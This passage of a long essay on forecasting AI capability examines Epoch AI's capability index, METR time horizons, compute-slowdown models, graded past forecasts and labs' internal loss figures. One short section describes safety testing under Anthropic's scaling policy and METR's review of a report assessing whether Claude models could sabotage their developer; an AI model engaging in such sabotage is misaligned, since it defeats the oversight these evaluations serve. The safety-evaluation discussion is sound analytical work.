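As with the developer multipliers from the MIT regression, a modest change in the slope greatly changes the estimated gain. Ho and colleagues were suspicious of the Llama 3.1 figure but had no strong reason to exclude it. When they estimated k from all models with known compute, which lets better recipes inflate k, the gain at the capability frontier fell to 2.7. A regression that included the release date gave a gain of 20.

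Estimating efficiency gains by finding newer models that match older ones with less compute is even less stable. GPT-5 came out a month after Grok 4, with similar capability and about a fifth of the compute. At that rate, efficiency would improve by a factor of 5¹², or about 244 million, in a year.

Refitting the index also changes k. In the September 2026 data, Llama 2 7B scores 98.4 and Llama 2 70B scores 113.6, so tenfold compute added 15 points in that family, while the paper implies 11. The 34-billion-parameter model scores slightly below the 13-billion one. These old, weak models have intervals 12 to 16 points wide, which makes them an unreliable basis for estimating a k that is then applied to frontier models.

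Even a rough slope is informative when two models differ enough. GPT-5 scores 23.8 points above GPT-4. Epoch estimates, again speculatively for GPT-5, that it used 3.1 times as much training compute. That difference predicts a gain of 4.6 points with the paper's average k and 7.6 with the newer Llama 2 slope, so training compute explains about a fifth to a third of the actual gain. GPT-4.5 used about ten times GPT-4's compute and scores 11.4 points higher. With the paper's slope, compute accounts for 80% of that gain, close to the three-quarters calculated from MMLU-Pro scores.

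The remainder includes more than training efficiency, because the index doesn't account for inference compute and any benefit from longer chains of thought ends up in b. A forecaster who treats b as a compute multiplier will credit the training recipe with gains that require extra inference compute for every answer.

### Did progress speed up?

Ho and colleagues fitted two joined straight lines to the models that set a new record on release, and estimated from the data that the lines meet in April 2024. Capability at the frontier rose by 0.35 units a year before then and 0.69 afterwards, which is 1.95 times as fast. Epoch AI likewise reports a 90% acceleration in April 2024 on the public index.

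In the team's tests on artificial data, the detection method usually caught a real doubling within two or three months, but it also reported an acceleration in 38% of the runs that contained none. The historical figure fell just short of the factor of 2 that the team had set as the threshold for reporting an acceleration. Epoch AI also points out that a real acceleration could be gradual, and a method built around a single break would describe it poorly.

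Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) is a better test. It compares eight shapes of trend, from a single straight line to a curve that reaches infinity at a finite date. The analysts fitted each one to the early data, predicted the next six months, then moved the cutoff forward and repeated this. Because the trends are scored on data not used to fit them, a flexible curve gains no advantage just by matching the earlier points closely.

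They used four measures: the index, METR's time horizon, an index built from individual maths questions, and one built from WeirdML V2, a coding test. On the first three, separate lines for reasoning and non-reasoning models fit best. The reasoning models started higher and improved two to three times as fast. Several accelerating curves fit nearly as well, so the exact shape of the trend is uncertain.

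On WeirdML V2, a single straight line fitted best. The benchmark gives models five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, conditions that recent reinforcement learning hasn't focused on. The data also include only about a year of models from before the change, so the test could have missed a real break. The three measures that did accelerate are weighted heavily towards maths and programming, where a computer can check answers and reinforcement learning works well. Progress on tasks without easily checked answers may not have sped up as much.

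Using data up to September 1, 2026, Epoch AI estimates that the reasoning frontier rises 14 points a year and the non-reasoning frontier 6. Its fitted lines put reasoning models 4.7 points ahead at their start in September 2024, equal to almost nine months of progress at the non-reasoning rate. But the lines are fitted to only 13 and 10 models, respectively, and Epoch counts every model released after GPT-4.5 as a reasoning model.

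Growth in training compute didn't double in 2024. A forecaster who read capability off a fixed compute curve would have missed the change completely.

The "twice as fast" claim depends on a point meaning the same thing all along the scale. Epoch AI intends a rise from 100 to 110 to be as impressive as one from 140 to 150. *General capability*, an essay on measuring AI progress, disputes that the intervals are equal. It compares the index to IQ, where modelling assumptions determine the intervals, and adds that benchmarks depend substantially on the models they are meant to measure. I think the objection is right about the spacing. If points near the top represented smaller gains than points lower down, some of the acceleration would disappear. The order of the models would not change, so comparisons that use only their order and release dates would still hold.

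### Is one number enough?

Models that score well on one benchmark tend to score well on others. Epoch AI compared 17 benchmarks and found a median rank correlation of 0.73 between pairs. The median was 0.79 for pairs in the same category, such as two coding tests, and 0.68 for pairs in different categories. The index had a median correlation of 0.90 with its benchmarks, with individual correlations from 0.46 to 0.96, but some of that correlation is automatic because the index is built from their scores.

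These correlations probably overstate how one-dimensional capability is among current competing models. Almost any two benchmarks will rank models from 2019 to 2025 in a similar order, because the later models are better at nearly everything. When only recent models are compared, rankings can differ more between benchmarks.

Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* examines the variation in benchmark scores that the main dimension doesn't explain. It applies principal component analysis to benchmarks created since 2023, using models with at least eight scores. The first component has positive weights on the listed benchmarks and accounts for about half the variance, well below the nearly 80% that Ruan and colleagues found for base models on eight older benchmarks.

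The second component is barely larger than random data would produce, but it has a recognisable pattern. Models score high on it when they do well on tests of office work and computer use but badly on video, visual physics and the hardest tier of FrontierMath. The five highest-scoring models are all Anthropic's, and the five lowest are all OpenAI's. The analysis filled in missing scores using those of similar models, and this may have affected both components.

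The index's errors also differ by developer. Ho and colleagues found that Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better than the index predicted on SWE-bench Verified, a software engineering test. On GeoBench, a test that uses images, Claude models did worse than predicted and Google's Gemini models did better.

A developer effect measured on the index therefore depends partly on the mix of benchmarks. Adding more computer-use tests would move Anthropic up relative to OpenAI without any change in training. Epoch AI publishes separate indices for maths, software engineering and cybersecurity, which help when a forecast concerns one field. (Anthropic has its own version, with hundreds of mostly internal benchmarks, and its scores aren't comparable with the public ones, according to *Epoch AI*, a reference page about the institute.)

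A dominant dimension could arise because one underlying ability improves performance on every task, or because developers work on many separate abilities at once to meet customer demand. Benchmark scores would look much the same in both cases, but the forecasts differ. In the first case, extra training compute should help even on tasks nobody has prepared for. In the second, progress on each task needs its own data and effort, and a developer that stops working on one skill will fall behind on it. Epoch takes the Claude pattern as slight evidence for the second explanation.

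Developers could also be tuning for the tests they advertise. To check, Ho and colleagues split recent benchmarks by whether leading developers had reported them. Models scored 0.12 units higher on the reported benchmarks, equivalent to about two and a half months of progress, but random splits often produced differences nearly as large. This result averages over all models, so it could hide heavier tuning by some developers.

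### How far apart the developers are

The next table uses Epoch AI's values as of September 1, 2026. The last column gives the time between the model's release and the release of the first model from any developer that scored at least as high.

| Developer | Best model | Index | Points behind the leader | Months behind at release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Claude Fable 5 | 162.5 | 0 | 0 |
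| OpenAI | GPT-5.5 Pro | 161.7 | 0.8 | 0 |
| Moonshot | Kimi K3 | 157.3 | 5.2 | 4.4 |
| Google DeepMind | Gemini 3.7 Flash | 157.1 | 5.4 | 5.3 |
| Alibaba | Qwen 3.8 Max | 156.4 | 6.1 | 4.9 |
| xAI | Grok 4.6 | 156.2 | 6.3 | 6.2 |
| DeepSeek | V4 Pro (August) | 155.2 | 7.3 | 6.2 |
| Meta | Muse Spark 1.2 | 155.2 | 7.3 | 5.9 |
| Z.ai | GLM-5.2 | 152.0 | 10.5 | 6.9 |
| Mistral | Medium 3.5 | 142.5 | 20.0 | 16.3 |

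The difference between Anthropic and OpenAI is recent and too small to mean anything. Claude Opus 4.5 reached GPT-5's level in November 2025, 3.6 months after GPT-5, and the next three Opus models were 2 to 3 months behind OpenAI. Google's position partly reflects timing. Its best model comes from the smaller Flash line, and Google was only 2.3 months behind when it released the larger Gemini 3.1 Pro in February.

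Lags like these are uncertain by a few months. Kimi K3 would be 7 months behind at the bottom of its 90% interval and just under 3 months behind at the top. That range somewhat overstates the uncertainty, because an error in the scale would also shift the models Kimi K3 is compared with.

According to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, the best open-weight models have trailed the best closed ones by an average of 4 months, or 8 points, since January 2026. An earlier Epoch AI estimate was 3 months and 7 points. In a separate comparison, Epoch AI found that Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of 7 months since 2023, with a range of 4 to 14 months.

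The reasoning frontier would take about seven months to gain eight points, so the 4-month figure looks too small. But the two averages may measure different things. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (2026) distinguishes the time since a closed model first matched an open model's score from the open model's distance to the best closed model at the time. The second gap can be much larger when the frontier has just jumped.

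The choice of index matters at least as much. That analysis uses the Intelligence Index from Artificial Analysis, a company that tests models, and finds GLM-5.2 level with GPT-5.4, which came out 3.4 months earlier. On Epoch's index, GLM-5.2 scores 4.5 points below GPT-5.4, and its lag is twice as long.

Public benchmarks may also overstate how capable open models are. Epoch AI mentions some evidence that developers of open models tune more aggressively for benchmarks. *How far behind are open models* compared public benchmarks with a separate set of private ones and concluded that the public ones understate the gap between open and closed models by almost a factor of two. Some of the private results for open models may be too low, however, because testers who want to keep their questions secret often run these models through outside hosting companies, which can degrade performance.

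## Forecasts from trends over time, and how they fared

A forecaster can plot an index against release date and extend the trend. On Epoch AI's index, for example, the reasoning frontier rises 14 points a year. An advantage of this method is that it needs no compute estimates, which exist for few of the systems with a measured time horizon. But the trend stays linear only while the inputs behind it keep growing at the same pace, and training compute is one of the most expensive of those inputs.

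### Why date and compute are hard to tell apart

The training compute of frontier models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, so its logarithm rises by nearly the same amount every year. A graph of capability against log compute therefore looks almost the same as a graph of capability against date. Methods also improve every year, so data on frontier models alone can't show how much of the yearly gain comes from compute.

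Suppose the index rises 14 points a year while compute grows about fivefold, or 0.7 orders of magnitude. One analyst thinks that ten times the compute adds 10 points, so compute contributes 7 points a year and better methods contribute the other 7. Another thinks that ten times the compute adds 20 points, which explains the whole rise. Both views fit the past perfectly, but their forecasts differ when compute growth halves on a logarithmic scale, to a factor of 2.2 a year.

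| Assumption | Points a year before the slowdown | Points a year after | Gain over the next five years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Progress depends only on the date | 14 | 14 | 70 |
| Compute gives half, and methods improve regardless | 14 | 10.5 | 52.5 |
| All progress depends on compute | 14 | 7 | 35 |

Epoch AI's slopes within model families, 7 to 11 points per tenfold increase in compute, seem to support the middle row, but they don't rule out the last one. Researchers need compute to run the experiments that lead to better methods, so slower growth in compute could slow the gains from better methods as well as the gains from compute itself.

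Neither extrapolating from training compute nor extrapolating from dates would have predicted the acceleration in AI capability in 2024, when growth in training compute didn't speed up. But an analyst who uses dates can at least refit the trend line without knowing what caused the acceleration.

### The time horizon and its trend

Many of these forecasts use METR's time horizon. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains how the organisation calculates it. For most tasks, METR pays skilled professionals to attempt the work and takes the geometric mean of their successful times. The tasks come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and a computer can check the results. METR runs each AI agent six times on every task and fits an S-curve:

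logit(probability of success) = b(ln h − ln t)

Here t is the time the task takes a person, and b sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. The agent succeeds half the time when t = h, so h is its 50% horizon. The 80% horizon is the shorter task length at which the curve gives an 80% success rate. Both horizons measure how long tasks take a person, and the agent itself usually works several times faster.

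The first five horizons in the next table come from Lee (2026), *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance*, and the last comes from Faisal (2026), *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*.

| Model | Released | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 2022 | 30 seconds |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 4 minutes |
| o1 | December 2024 | 40 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12 hours |
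| GPT-6 Astra | 2026 | about a working week |

The original paper, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), found that the horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019, or grown 3.3 times a year, and noted that the trend might have sped up in 2024. With a larger set of tasks, METR (2026) measured a doubling time of 131 days for models released since 2023, or 6.9 times a year. The latest figure, in Faisal's account of METR's November update, is 3.6 months, or about 10 times a year. Going from a horizon of one working week to one working month would take two doublings, or about 7 months at the latest rate and 14 at the original one.

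Time horizons for individual models are much less certain than the trend. The confidence interval for Claude Opus 4.6 runs from 5 to 66 hours because the model solved some of the hardest tasks in the set, leaving little evidence of where its ability ends. METR warned that the old test was unreliable above 16 hours. Its November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), added much longer tasks, though some of the human times for these are estimates.

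ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, recalculated the results allowing for errors in the estimates of how long the tasks take humans. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version, though a plausible systematic error could raise or lower the horizons themselves by a factor of 2.3. An error that multiplies every horizon by the same amount does not change the slope of the trend. The choice of tasks affects the doubling time more, since METR's switch to a larger task set had shortened its estimate for the period since 2023 from 165 days to 131.

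Multiplying the time a task takes humans by a given factor doesn't always make it harder for AI by the same amount. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, fitted a flexible curve to results from 26 AI systems on 228 tasks. Difficulty hardly rose between 2 and 30 minutes of human time, but rose steadily outside that range. A jump from 3 to 30 minutes is therefore much easier than one from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold. On Lee's figures, frontier models took most of the 21 months between GPT-4 and o1 to cross the easier range, then moved faster through the harder one. The recent acceleration would look even larger if progress were measured by difficulty instead of human time.

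### From compute growth to horizon growth

Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, worked out what should happen to the trend if compute grows more slowly. They start by assuming that the horizon Y depends on effective compute, with C for training compute and A for the multiplier:

Y = F(AC)

The multiplier grows through research, which needs experimental compute E:

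dA/dt ∝ A^(1−β) E^λ

This equation comes from the economics of innovation. A larger β means that ideas get harder to find more quickly, and a larger λ means that extra experiments are more productive. Dividing both sides by A shows that the growth rate of A is proportional to E^λ/A^β. If E^λ grows faster than A^β, progress speeds up until A^β catches up. If it grows more slowly, progress slows down. The growth rate settles when the two grow equally fast. With g for the yearly growth in the logarithm of each quantity, this means

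g_A = (λ/β) g_E

The growth of the horizon is

g_Y = γ(g_C + g_A)

where γ is the percentage by which the horizon lengthens when effective compute rises by 1%. If a company always divides its research and development compute between training and experiments in the same proportions, C and E both grow at the same rate as the total, g. The equations then combine into

g_Y = γ(1 + λ/β) g

If γ is constant, horizon growth is proportional to compute growth, so halving compute growth halves horizon growth. Whitfill and colleagues argue that γ must have been constant from 2019 to 2025, because the horizon and compute both grew at steady rates. A constant γ also means F is a power law.

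They estimate γ at about 0.45 and λ/β at about 0.95. Ten times the training compute with unchanged algorithms would therefore multiply the horizon by 2.8, while ten times the compute for both training and experiments would multiply it by almost eight.

The forecast uses OpenAI's own projections of its compute spending up to 2030, as reported by The Information, and assumes that growth afterwards stays at its 2029–2030 rate. Compute follows the old trend until about 2028 and then grows more slowly. In this forecast, a one-month horizon at 50% reliability arrives in 2033, compared with 2029 if the old trend continued. At 80% reliability, the delay is seven years.

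The delay is longer at 80% because those horizons start shorter, so more of the remaining growth happens after the slowdown. Suppose the horizon doubles every 7 months until compute growth halves, and every 14 months after that. A milestone 3 doublings past the change arrives 21 months late, and one 8 doublings past it arrives 56 months late.

### Will compute growth slow?

In 2025, Edelman and Ho of Epoch AI argued that larger projects take longer to finish, which is a reason to expect a slowdown even if investors remain willing to pay. They estimate that a developer can buy chips in about half a year, but that building a large data centre takes one to three years and a new chip factory four to five. Each tenfold increase in the scale of a company's compute adds roughly a year of lead time.

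OpenAI then had over $15 billion worth of compute, growing 2.2-fold a year. Extending that growth gives a trillion-dollar cluster around 2030, but lead times would delay it to around 2035. Edelman and Ho say the later date could be too pessimistic, because investors might learn about returns before a project is complete, and because some builders are unusually fast, such as xAI, which built its Colossus data centre in 122 days.

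Whitfill and colleagues' argument concerns a company's whole stock of compute. Training runs could keep growing fivefold a year for another year or two if companies moved compute out of other uses. Epoch AI's November 2026 figure for growth in the training compute of frontier language models is still fivefold a year, so Whitfill and colleagues' model has not yet been tested against a slowdown in training compute.

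Moving compute into training would break their assumption of fixed proportions. They take training to be about a tenth of OpenAI's research and development compute. If total compute grows 2.2-fold a year and training compute grows fivefold, experimental compute grows 1.9-fold in the first year and 1.4-fold in the second. With the same γ and λ/β, the horizon would grow about 1.4 times as fast as the simple formula implies in the first year and 1.2 times as fast in the second.

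### How well the proportional rule holds up

To test whether γ is constant, Whitfill and colleagues used two model families, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, in which the recipe stays nearly fixed while compute varies. They fitted straight lines to log horizon against log compute, with one shared slope and a separate intercept for each combination of family and benchmark. The shared slope explained 91% of the variation left after accounting for the intercepts. This rose to 95% when they adjusted for how far each model departed from Hoffmann's balance of parameters and data.

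The fit is good over about four orders of magnitude of compute, but it comes from only two model families. Most of the 30 data points are horizons inferred from other benchmarks, and METR's tests were run less carefully than usual on the Llama models. The points also level off slightly at the top. A curve with falling returns fits somewhat better, and it puts the delay in reaching a one-week horizon at 50% reliability at seven years instead of two.

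The assumption of steady horizon growth has fared worse. If horizons had kept doubling every seven months from o3's roughly 110 minutes in April 2025, they would have reached a 40-hour working week in November 2027. GPT-6 Astra reached that length about a year earlier, although on a different set of tasks. Training compute didn't grow correspondingly faster, so γ or the growth of A must have risen, probably through reinforcement learning and longer reasoning. The proportional rule can still hold from a faster starting rate, but its central estimate, based on 2019 to 2025, is too low for 2026.

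Because research also needs people, Whitfill and colleagues add staff to the second equation. If OpenAI's staff keeps growing 1.6-fold a year, halving compute growth then cuts horizon growth by about 45% instead of 50%.

The most contested assumption is that research is limited by compute rather than labour. This rules out a software-only singularity, in which AI systems find better algorithms, the improved systems do more research, and progress accelerates without more chips. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) attributes most of a recent acceleration at Anthropic to AI-assisted research, which makes the assumption harder to defend.

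The paper's own numbers allow a rough check. Suppose AI takes over all research labour, and the amount of this labour grows in proportion to A times compute. If α is labour's share in producing research, the growth of the multiplier becomes

g_A = (λ/β) g / (1 − αλ/β)

The paper uses an estimate of 0.67 for α, so the denominator is 0.36. Algorithms would then improve 2.6 times as fast as compute grows, on a logarithmic scale, instead of 0.95 times. Progress would be much faster, but if compute growth slowed, progress would still slow in proportion. If λ/β were above 1.5, the denominator would be negative, and progress would keep accelerating even with a fixed stock of chips rather than settle at a steady rate. Estimates of λ/β aren't precise enough to exclude this, so the seven-year delay applies only without that feedback.

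### What ten times more compute buys

The forum post *10x more training compute = 5x greater task length (kind of)* estimated the return on compute directly by combining METR's horizons with Epoch AI's compute estimates. On a log-log plot, the slope was 0.694, so ten times the training compute went with a horizon about five times as long. The line explained 73% of the variation, and the horizon correlated more closely with release date than with compute.

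The "kind of" in the title is an important qualifier because later models had better methods as well as more compute, and the fivefold figure combines both effects. Qwen2 72B, for example, used about as much compute as GPT-3.5 but had a much longer horizon. For four GPT models alone, the figure fell to 3.2, not far from the 2.8 that Whitfill and colleagues found within families. METR had few horizons for open models at the time, and Epoch had no compute figures for o1, o3 and several other leading models.

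The post also extrapolated its line, predicting a horizon of about 2.5 months at 10³¹ FLOP. On the same line, a 40-hour horizon would require at least 4 × 10²⁸ FLOP. GPT-6 Astra reached roughly that horizon with 3 × 10²⁶ to 10²⁷ FLOP, going by Infobae's account of its training run. Within about a year and a half, the line had therefore proved to overestimate the compute needed by a factor of 40 or more, because it assumed a fixed return on compute based largely on models without reinforcement learning.

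Whitfill and colleagues reversed the calculation to estimate how fast methods improve. They took the growth of the horizon, the growth of compute and γ as given, and attributed the remaining growth in the horizon to A. Their estimate was a factor of 3.5 a year, close to older estimates, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 2 to 37. Compute is the main source of longer horizons at the bottom of that range but matters much less than methods at the top.

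Redwood Research's *What does 10x-ing effective compute get you?* measures ability on a human scale instead. It estimates that each tenfold increase in effective compute raises an AI system's ability by about 1.2 standard deviations within a profession, and also allows three times as many copies to run, each 1.25 times as fast. One standard deviation takes someone from the middle of a profession to the 84th percentile, and another takes them to the 98th. Redwood estimates that effective compute grows about 15-fold a year, so a year's progress would raise ability by about 1.4 standard deviations.

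Part of the evidence comes from exams with known human results. GPT-4 beat GPT-3.5 by 1.2 standard deviations on the law school admission test, 0.5 on the SAT, and 1.0 and 1.4 on the quantitative and verbal parts of the GRE, a graduate school admission test. Redwood guesses that GPT-4 had 1 to 1.5 orders of magnitude more effective compute, which gives an average gain of 0.7 to 1.0 standard deviations per order of magnitude, a little below the headline figure. Comparisons with human brain size and with AlphaGo Zero, a program that taught itself Go, point to higher values of 2 to 6, but the analogy with language models is loose.

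Redwood also found gains of about one standard deviation in competitive programming and mathematics from o1-preview to o1, and again from o1 to o3. OpenAI said that o3 used ten times o1's compute, but if that increase was mainly in reinforcement learning, total training compute grew much less. Redwood says its estimate has "huge error bars." A forecaster who applies 1.2 standard deviations to raw compute and then adds the effect of better methods separately would count those methods twice.

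### Grading the older forecasts

The best-known forecast from compute is Ajeya Cotra's 2020 report on biological anchors. Cotra estimated how much compute it would take to train an AI system as capable as a person, using comparisons such as the computing capacity of the brain. The report then estimated how soon developers could afford that much compute, counting better algorithms as additional compute. Its median date for human-level AI was in the early 2050s.

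*What Happened With Bio Anchors?* reviews the inputs to Cotra's forecast, drawing on a 2025 report card by John Crox. Cotra was close on how much companies would spend and how quickly chips would get cheaper. The forecast left out longer training runs and put algorithmic progress at about 30% a year, while Epoch AI's data suggest a factor of 3 a year.

The errors compound over five years. Runs grew about 1.5 times longer each year by Epoch's figures, so leaving this out understates compute about eightfold. For algorithmic progress, a factor of 3 a year compounds to 243, while 30% a year compounds to 3.7, so the error is about 65-fold. This second error affects estimates of what compute yields, not of how much compute developers would have.

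Together, the two errors lower the growth of effective compute from a factor of 10.7 a year to about 3, which is roughly half as fast on a logarithmic scale. A target 12 orders of magnitude away would take 12 years to reach at the higher rate and about 25 at the lower one. Nobody can check the final date yet, but it now looks decades too late, and these errors are large enough to explain why.

The low figure for algorithms came mostly from Hernandez and Brown's AlexNet study, in which the compute needed to match AlexNet's performance halved every 16 months. Cotra assumed that progress towards human-level AI would be slower, because researchers can't optimise directly for a task nobody has achieved. Later work found that efficiency improves much faster on hard tasks than on easy ones, and matching AlexNet was an easy task by 2019. Cotra had written that this part of the model got the least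 research time.

Short-range forecasts have also been too low. In January 2026, when the longest measured 50% horizon was about 5 hours, Cotra predicted that it would reach 24 hours by the end of the year, with a 20th to 80th percentile range of 15 to 40 hours. By March, after Claude Opus 4.6, Cotra considered the forecast much too conservative (*I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, 2026). The November figure of about a working week is near the top of that range. Cotra's forecast didn't use a compute estimate. It extended the trend over time at a rate only slightly faster than the long-run one.

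In *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026), Benjamin Todd, founder of the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, scored a wider set of predictions against 18 months of progress. He found that the public and superforecasters (people with the best records at predicting geopolitical events) underestimated progress the most. AI experts also underestimated it, but by less, while company leaders were slightly too optimistic.

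| Quantity | Forecast for the end of 2026 | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath score (Todd) | 32% | 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test (Todd) | 23% | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| 80% time horizon (most forecasters) | 3 hours | reached in April 2026 |
| 80% time horizon (Todd) | 6 hours | on track in October 2026 |
| OpenAI and Anthropic's combined yearly revenue (superforecasters) | $90 billion | $100 billion by July 2026 |

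The largest forecasting errors were in mathematics. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median estimate was that AI would solve an open problem such as a Millennium Prize problem in about 2054. In September 2026, OpenAI published a solution to one of them, the Navier–Stokes problem. Todd had estimated a 7% chance that AI would solve such a problem by the end of 2027.

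Todd blames two of his own mistakes. In early 2025, it wasn't clear whether the faster trend that began in 2024 would last, so he forecast a rate about halfway between the old and new trends. He also underrated small gains at low scores. In logits, a rise from 2% to 4% is nearly as large as one from 10% to 20%.

Both mistakes came from a change in the return on each unit of training compute, together with growth in reinforcement learning and inference that a curve fitted before 2024 leaves out. Frontier training compute itself grew at roughly its usual rate throughout this period, so even a forecaster who had known it exactly would have made too low a forecast with such a curve.

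The scoring is limited because Todd chose the predictions, several of them his own, and because the biggest misses were in mathematics and programming, where computers can check the answers. Forecasters correctly expected little effect on economic growth and employment so far, and most of Todd's formal forecasts fell within his stated ranges.

### Benchmark horizons and real work

In November 2026, the writer Ramez Naam objected in *The Real World vs the Graphs* that the trend itself is misleading. He used data that OpenAI and Google published about AI agents doing their own research work. At Google, agents succeeded 80% of the time on tasks that take a person about 9 minutes. At OpenAI the figure was 16 minutes, which Naam had raised to allow for ambiguous tasks and faulty tools.

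Naam estimated benchmark horizons for the same systems using a rule of thumb that the 80% horizon doubles with every 5 points on Epoch AI's index. The estimates were about nine hours for OpenAI and six hours for Google, which are 33 and 41 times as long as the tasks measured at each company. Naam adds that the gap is widening, because OpenAI's 80% horizon grew far more slowly from June to October than the extrapolated trend.

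METR had already answered part of this objection. Its human times come from people new to each project, like a recent hire or a contractor, and a specialist who knows the code can be up to ten times as fast. METR also says that its tasks are cleaner than ordinary work and that agents do much worse when people judge their results as a whole. Naam accepts these points but replies that a factor of ten would still leave a gap of a factor of about 3 or 4, which messier tasks could plausibly explain.

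The size of the gap also depends on the success rate. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) gives estimated success rates for two ranges of task length. The horizons below come from an S-curve drawn through each month's two estimates, so they are rough, especially at 80%.

| | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Success on 2- to 4-hour tasks | 23% | 46% |
| Success on 4- to 8-hour tasks | 13% | 35% |
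| Implied 50% horizon | 51 minutes | 2.2 hours |
| Implied 80% horizon | 13 minutes | 16 minutes |

At 50% reliability, the horizon on OpenAI's work doubled about every five months, not much slower than METR's 3.6 months, but at 80% reliability it hardly grew. Agents became much better at long tasks while still failing often on short ones, perhaps because some short tasks depend on knowledge or judgement that agents lack. Naam's slow growth therefore applies to work that needs high reliability, but not to progress on longer tasks where people can check and retry.

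Results also depend on the type of work. OpenAI's agents succeeded on 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but on only 25% of those that involved writing code to run models. Two companies could therefore report different horizons for the same model because their researchers give it different jobs. OpenAI also estimated how long its tasks would take people, while METR timed people on most of its own.

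Other tests support the view that benchmarks overstate AI's ability to do open-ended work. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) found that none of six models, including the two with the highest scores on Epoch AI's index, met the standard that Epoch AI expects of its employees. METR's November update included tasks that require judgement. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that METR's staff thought none of the evaluations designed by AI models were useful, and that models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

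Forecasters could adjust fairly easily for a constant gap between the benchmark and real work. A factor of 33 is about five doublings, so real work would trail the benchmark by about 18 months at the current pace. If horizons on real work double every five months instead, that lag grows by about five months each year, and dates forecast from METR's trend line become less accurate the further ahead they are.

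## Measurements from inside the labs

Developers know how much compute they used and can measure the loss of their base models, while outsiders can only estimate both. Developers publish very little of this data. But Anthropic once tied its safety tests to effective compute, OpenAI and Microsoft released loss figures in November 2026, and METR spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data.

### Effective compute as a trigger for safety tests

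The 2023 version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy required the company to test its models for dangerous capabilities after every fourfold rise in effective compute, even in the middle of a training run. It also required tests every three months, to catch gains from fine-tuning and better tools. Anthropic was to estimate effective compute from a measure that changes smoothly with scale, such as loss on a test set.

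In principle, a developer can estimate effective compute from the scaling law of an older training recipe. With Hoffmann's published exponents, a fourfold rise in effective compute removes about 19% of the loss above the floor. If training compute grows fivefold a year and methods improve threefold, a developer reaches the fourfold trigger about every six months. With growth in raw compute alone, it would take about ten months.

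The 2024 version applied the factor of four to automated tests in risk-relevant domains. It also required a new assessment after six months' worth of fine-tuning and similar improvements, because these can make a model more dangerous without lowering its pretraining loss.

Outsiders had few ways to check the measurements. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) examined Anthropic's argument that Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 posed a very low risk of sabotage, and that the same would hold for some future models. The argument relied partly on new models being continuous with earlier ones. Anthropic told METR how much effective compute had grown between models, which gave the public some assurance about a claim it couldn't assess itself.

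Anthropic also said in its August 2026 risk report that Claude wrote a "large majority" of its production code and that its research was significantly faster as a result, though not yet twice as fast, according to Benzinga (2026). Anthropic was less confident of this than before because its most concrete tests had begun to saturate.

### OpenAI's loss figures

Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, published *Perplexity and Intelligence* on November 22, 2026. It includes a graph of the loss of OpenAI's base models since GPT-3.5. OpenAI calls the measure log-perplexity, another name for loss. Perplexity is e raised to the power of the loss. A model with a perplexity of 2 is, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing between two equally likely tokens.

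Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit* describes the test text as a fixed, held-out snapshot of OpenAI's own code. Pachocki left out GPT-2 and GPT-3 because their training data makes how well they predict code a poor guide to their general ability.

| Model | Log-perplexity | Perplexity | Typical probability of the right token | Ability Pachocki links to this level |
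|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.99 | 2.69 | 37% | fluent conversation |
| GPT-4 | 0.91 | 2.48 | 40% | useful chains of thought |
| Unnamed later model | 0.76 | 2.14 | 47% | groundbreaking results in mathematics |
| Level not yet reached | 0.68 to 0.70 | 1.97 to 2.01 | about 50% | unknown |

Small differences in loss compound over a passage of text. For 100 tokens of code, the model with a loss of 0.76 typically gives the exact sequence a probability about 3 million times as high as GPT-4 does.

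OpenAI had been testing its models on open mathematical problems for more than a year. Pachocki writes that the breakthroughs began once the company switched to the model with a loss of about 0.76. Pachocki expects more "transformative capabilities" at a loss of 0.68 to 0.70 but doesn't know what they will be.

Loss was mostly flat from GPT-4 to GPT-5.2, then fell steeply in 2026 through GPT-6.2 and further in an unreleased model. GPT-4.5 was an exception to the flat stretch, with about the same loss as the much later GPT-5.5, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's reading of the graph.

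The flat stretch makes it hard to forecast capability from loss alone. GPT-5 scores 23.8 points above GPT-4 on Epoch AI's index, and hardly any of that gain can have come from lower loss. A forecaster who knew OpenAI's losses exactly but ignored reinforcement learning and longer reasoning would have predicted almost no progress for nearly three years.

Pachocki attributes most of the 2026 fall to long-term research and investment in compute, and a smaller part to AI automating the work. But AI has contributed meaningfully to the design of OpenAI's most recent models, and Pachocki thinks it could produce a wave of fundamental advances in pretraining as soon as 2027.

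### How much compute a drop in loss is worth

One weakness Pachocki acknowledges is that nobody knows the floor, E. It makes a large difference to any estimate of effective compute. If L = E + aC^(−b), then the growth in effective compute between two models with losses L₁ and L₂ is

C₂/C₁ = ((L₁ − E)/(L₂ − E))^(1/b)

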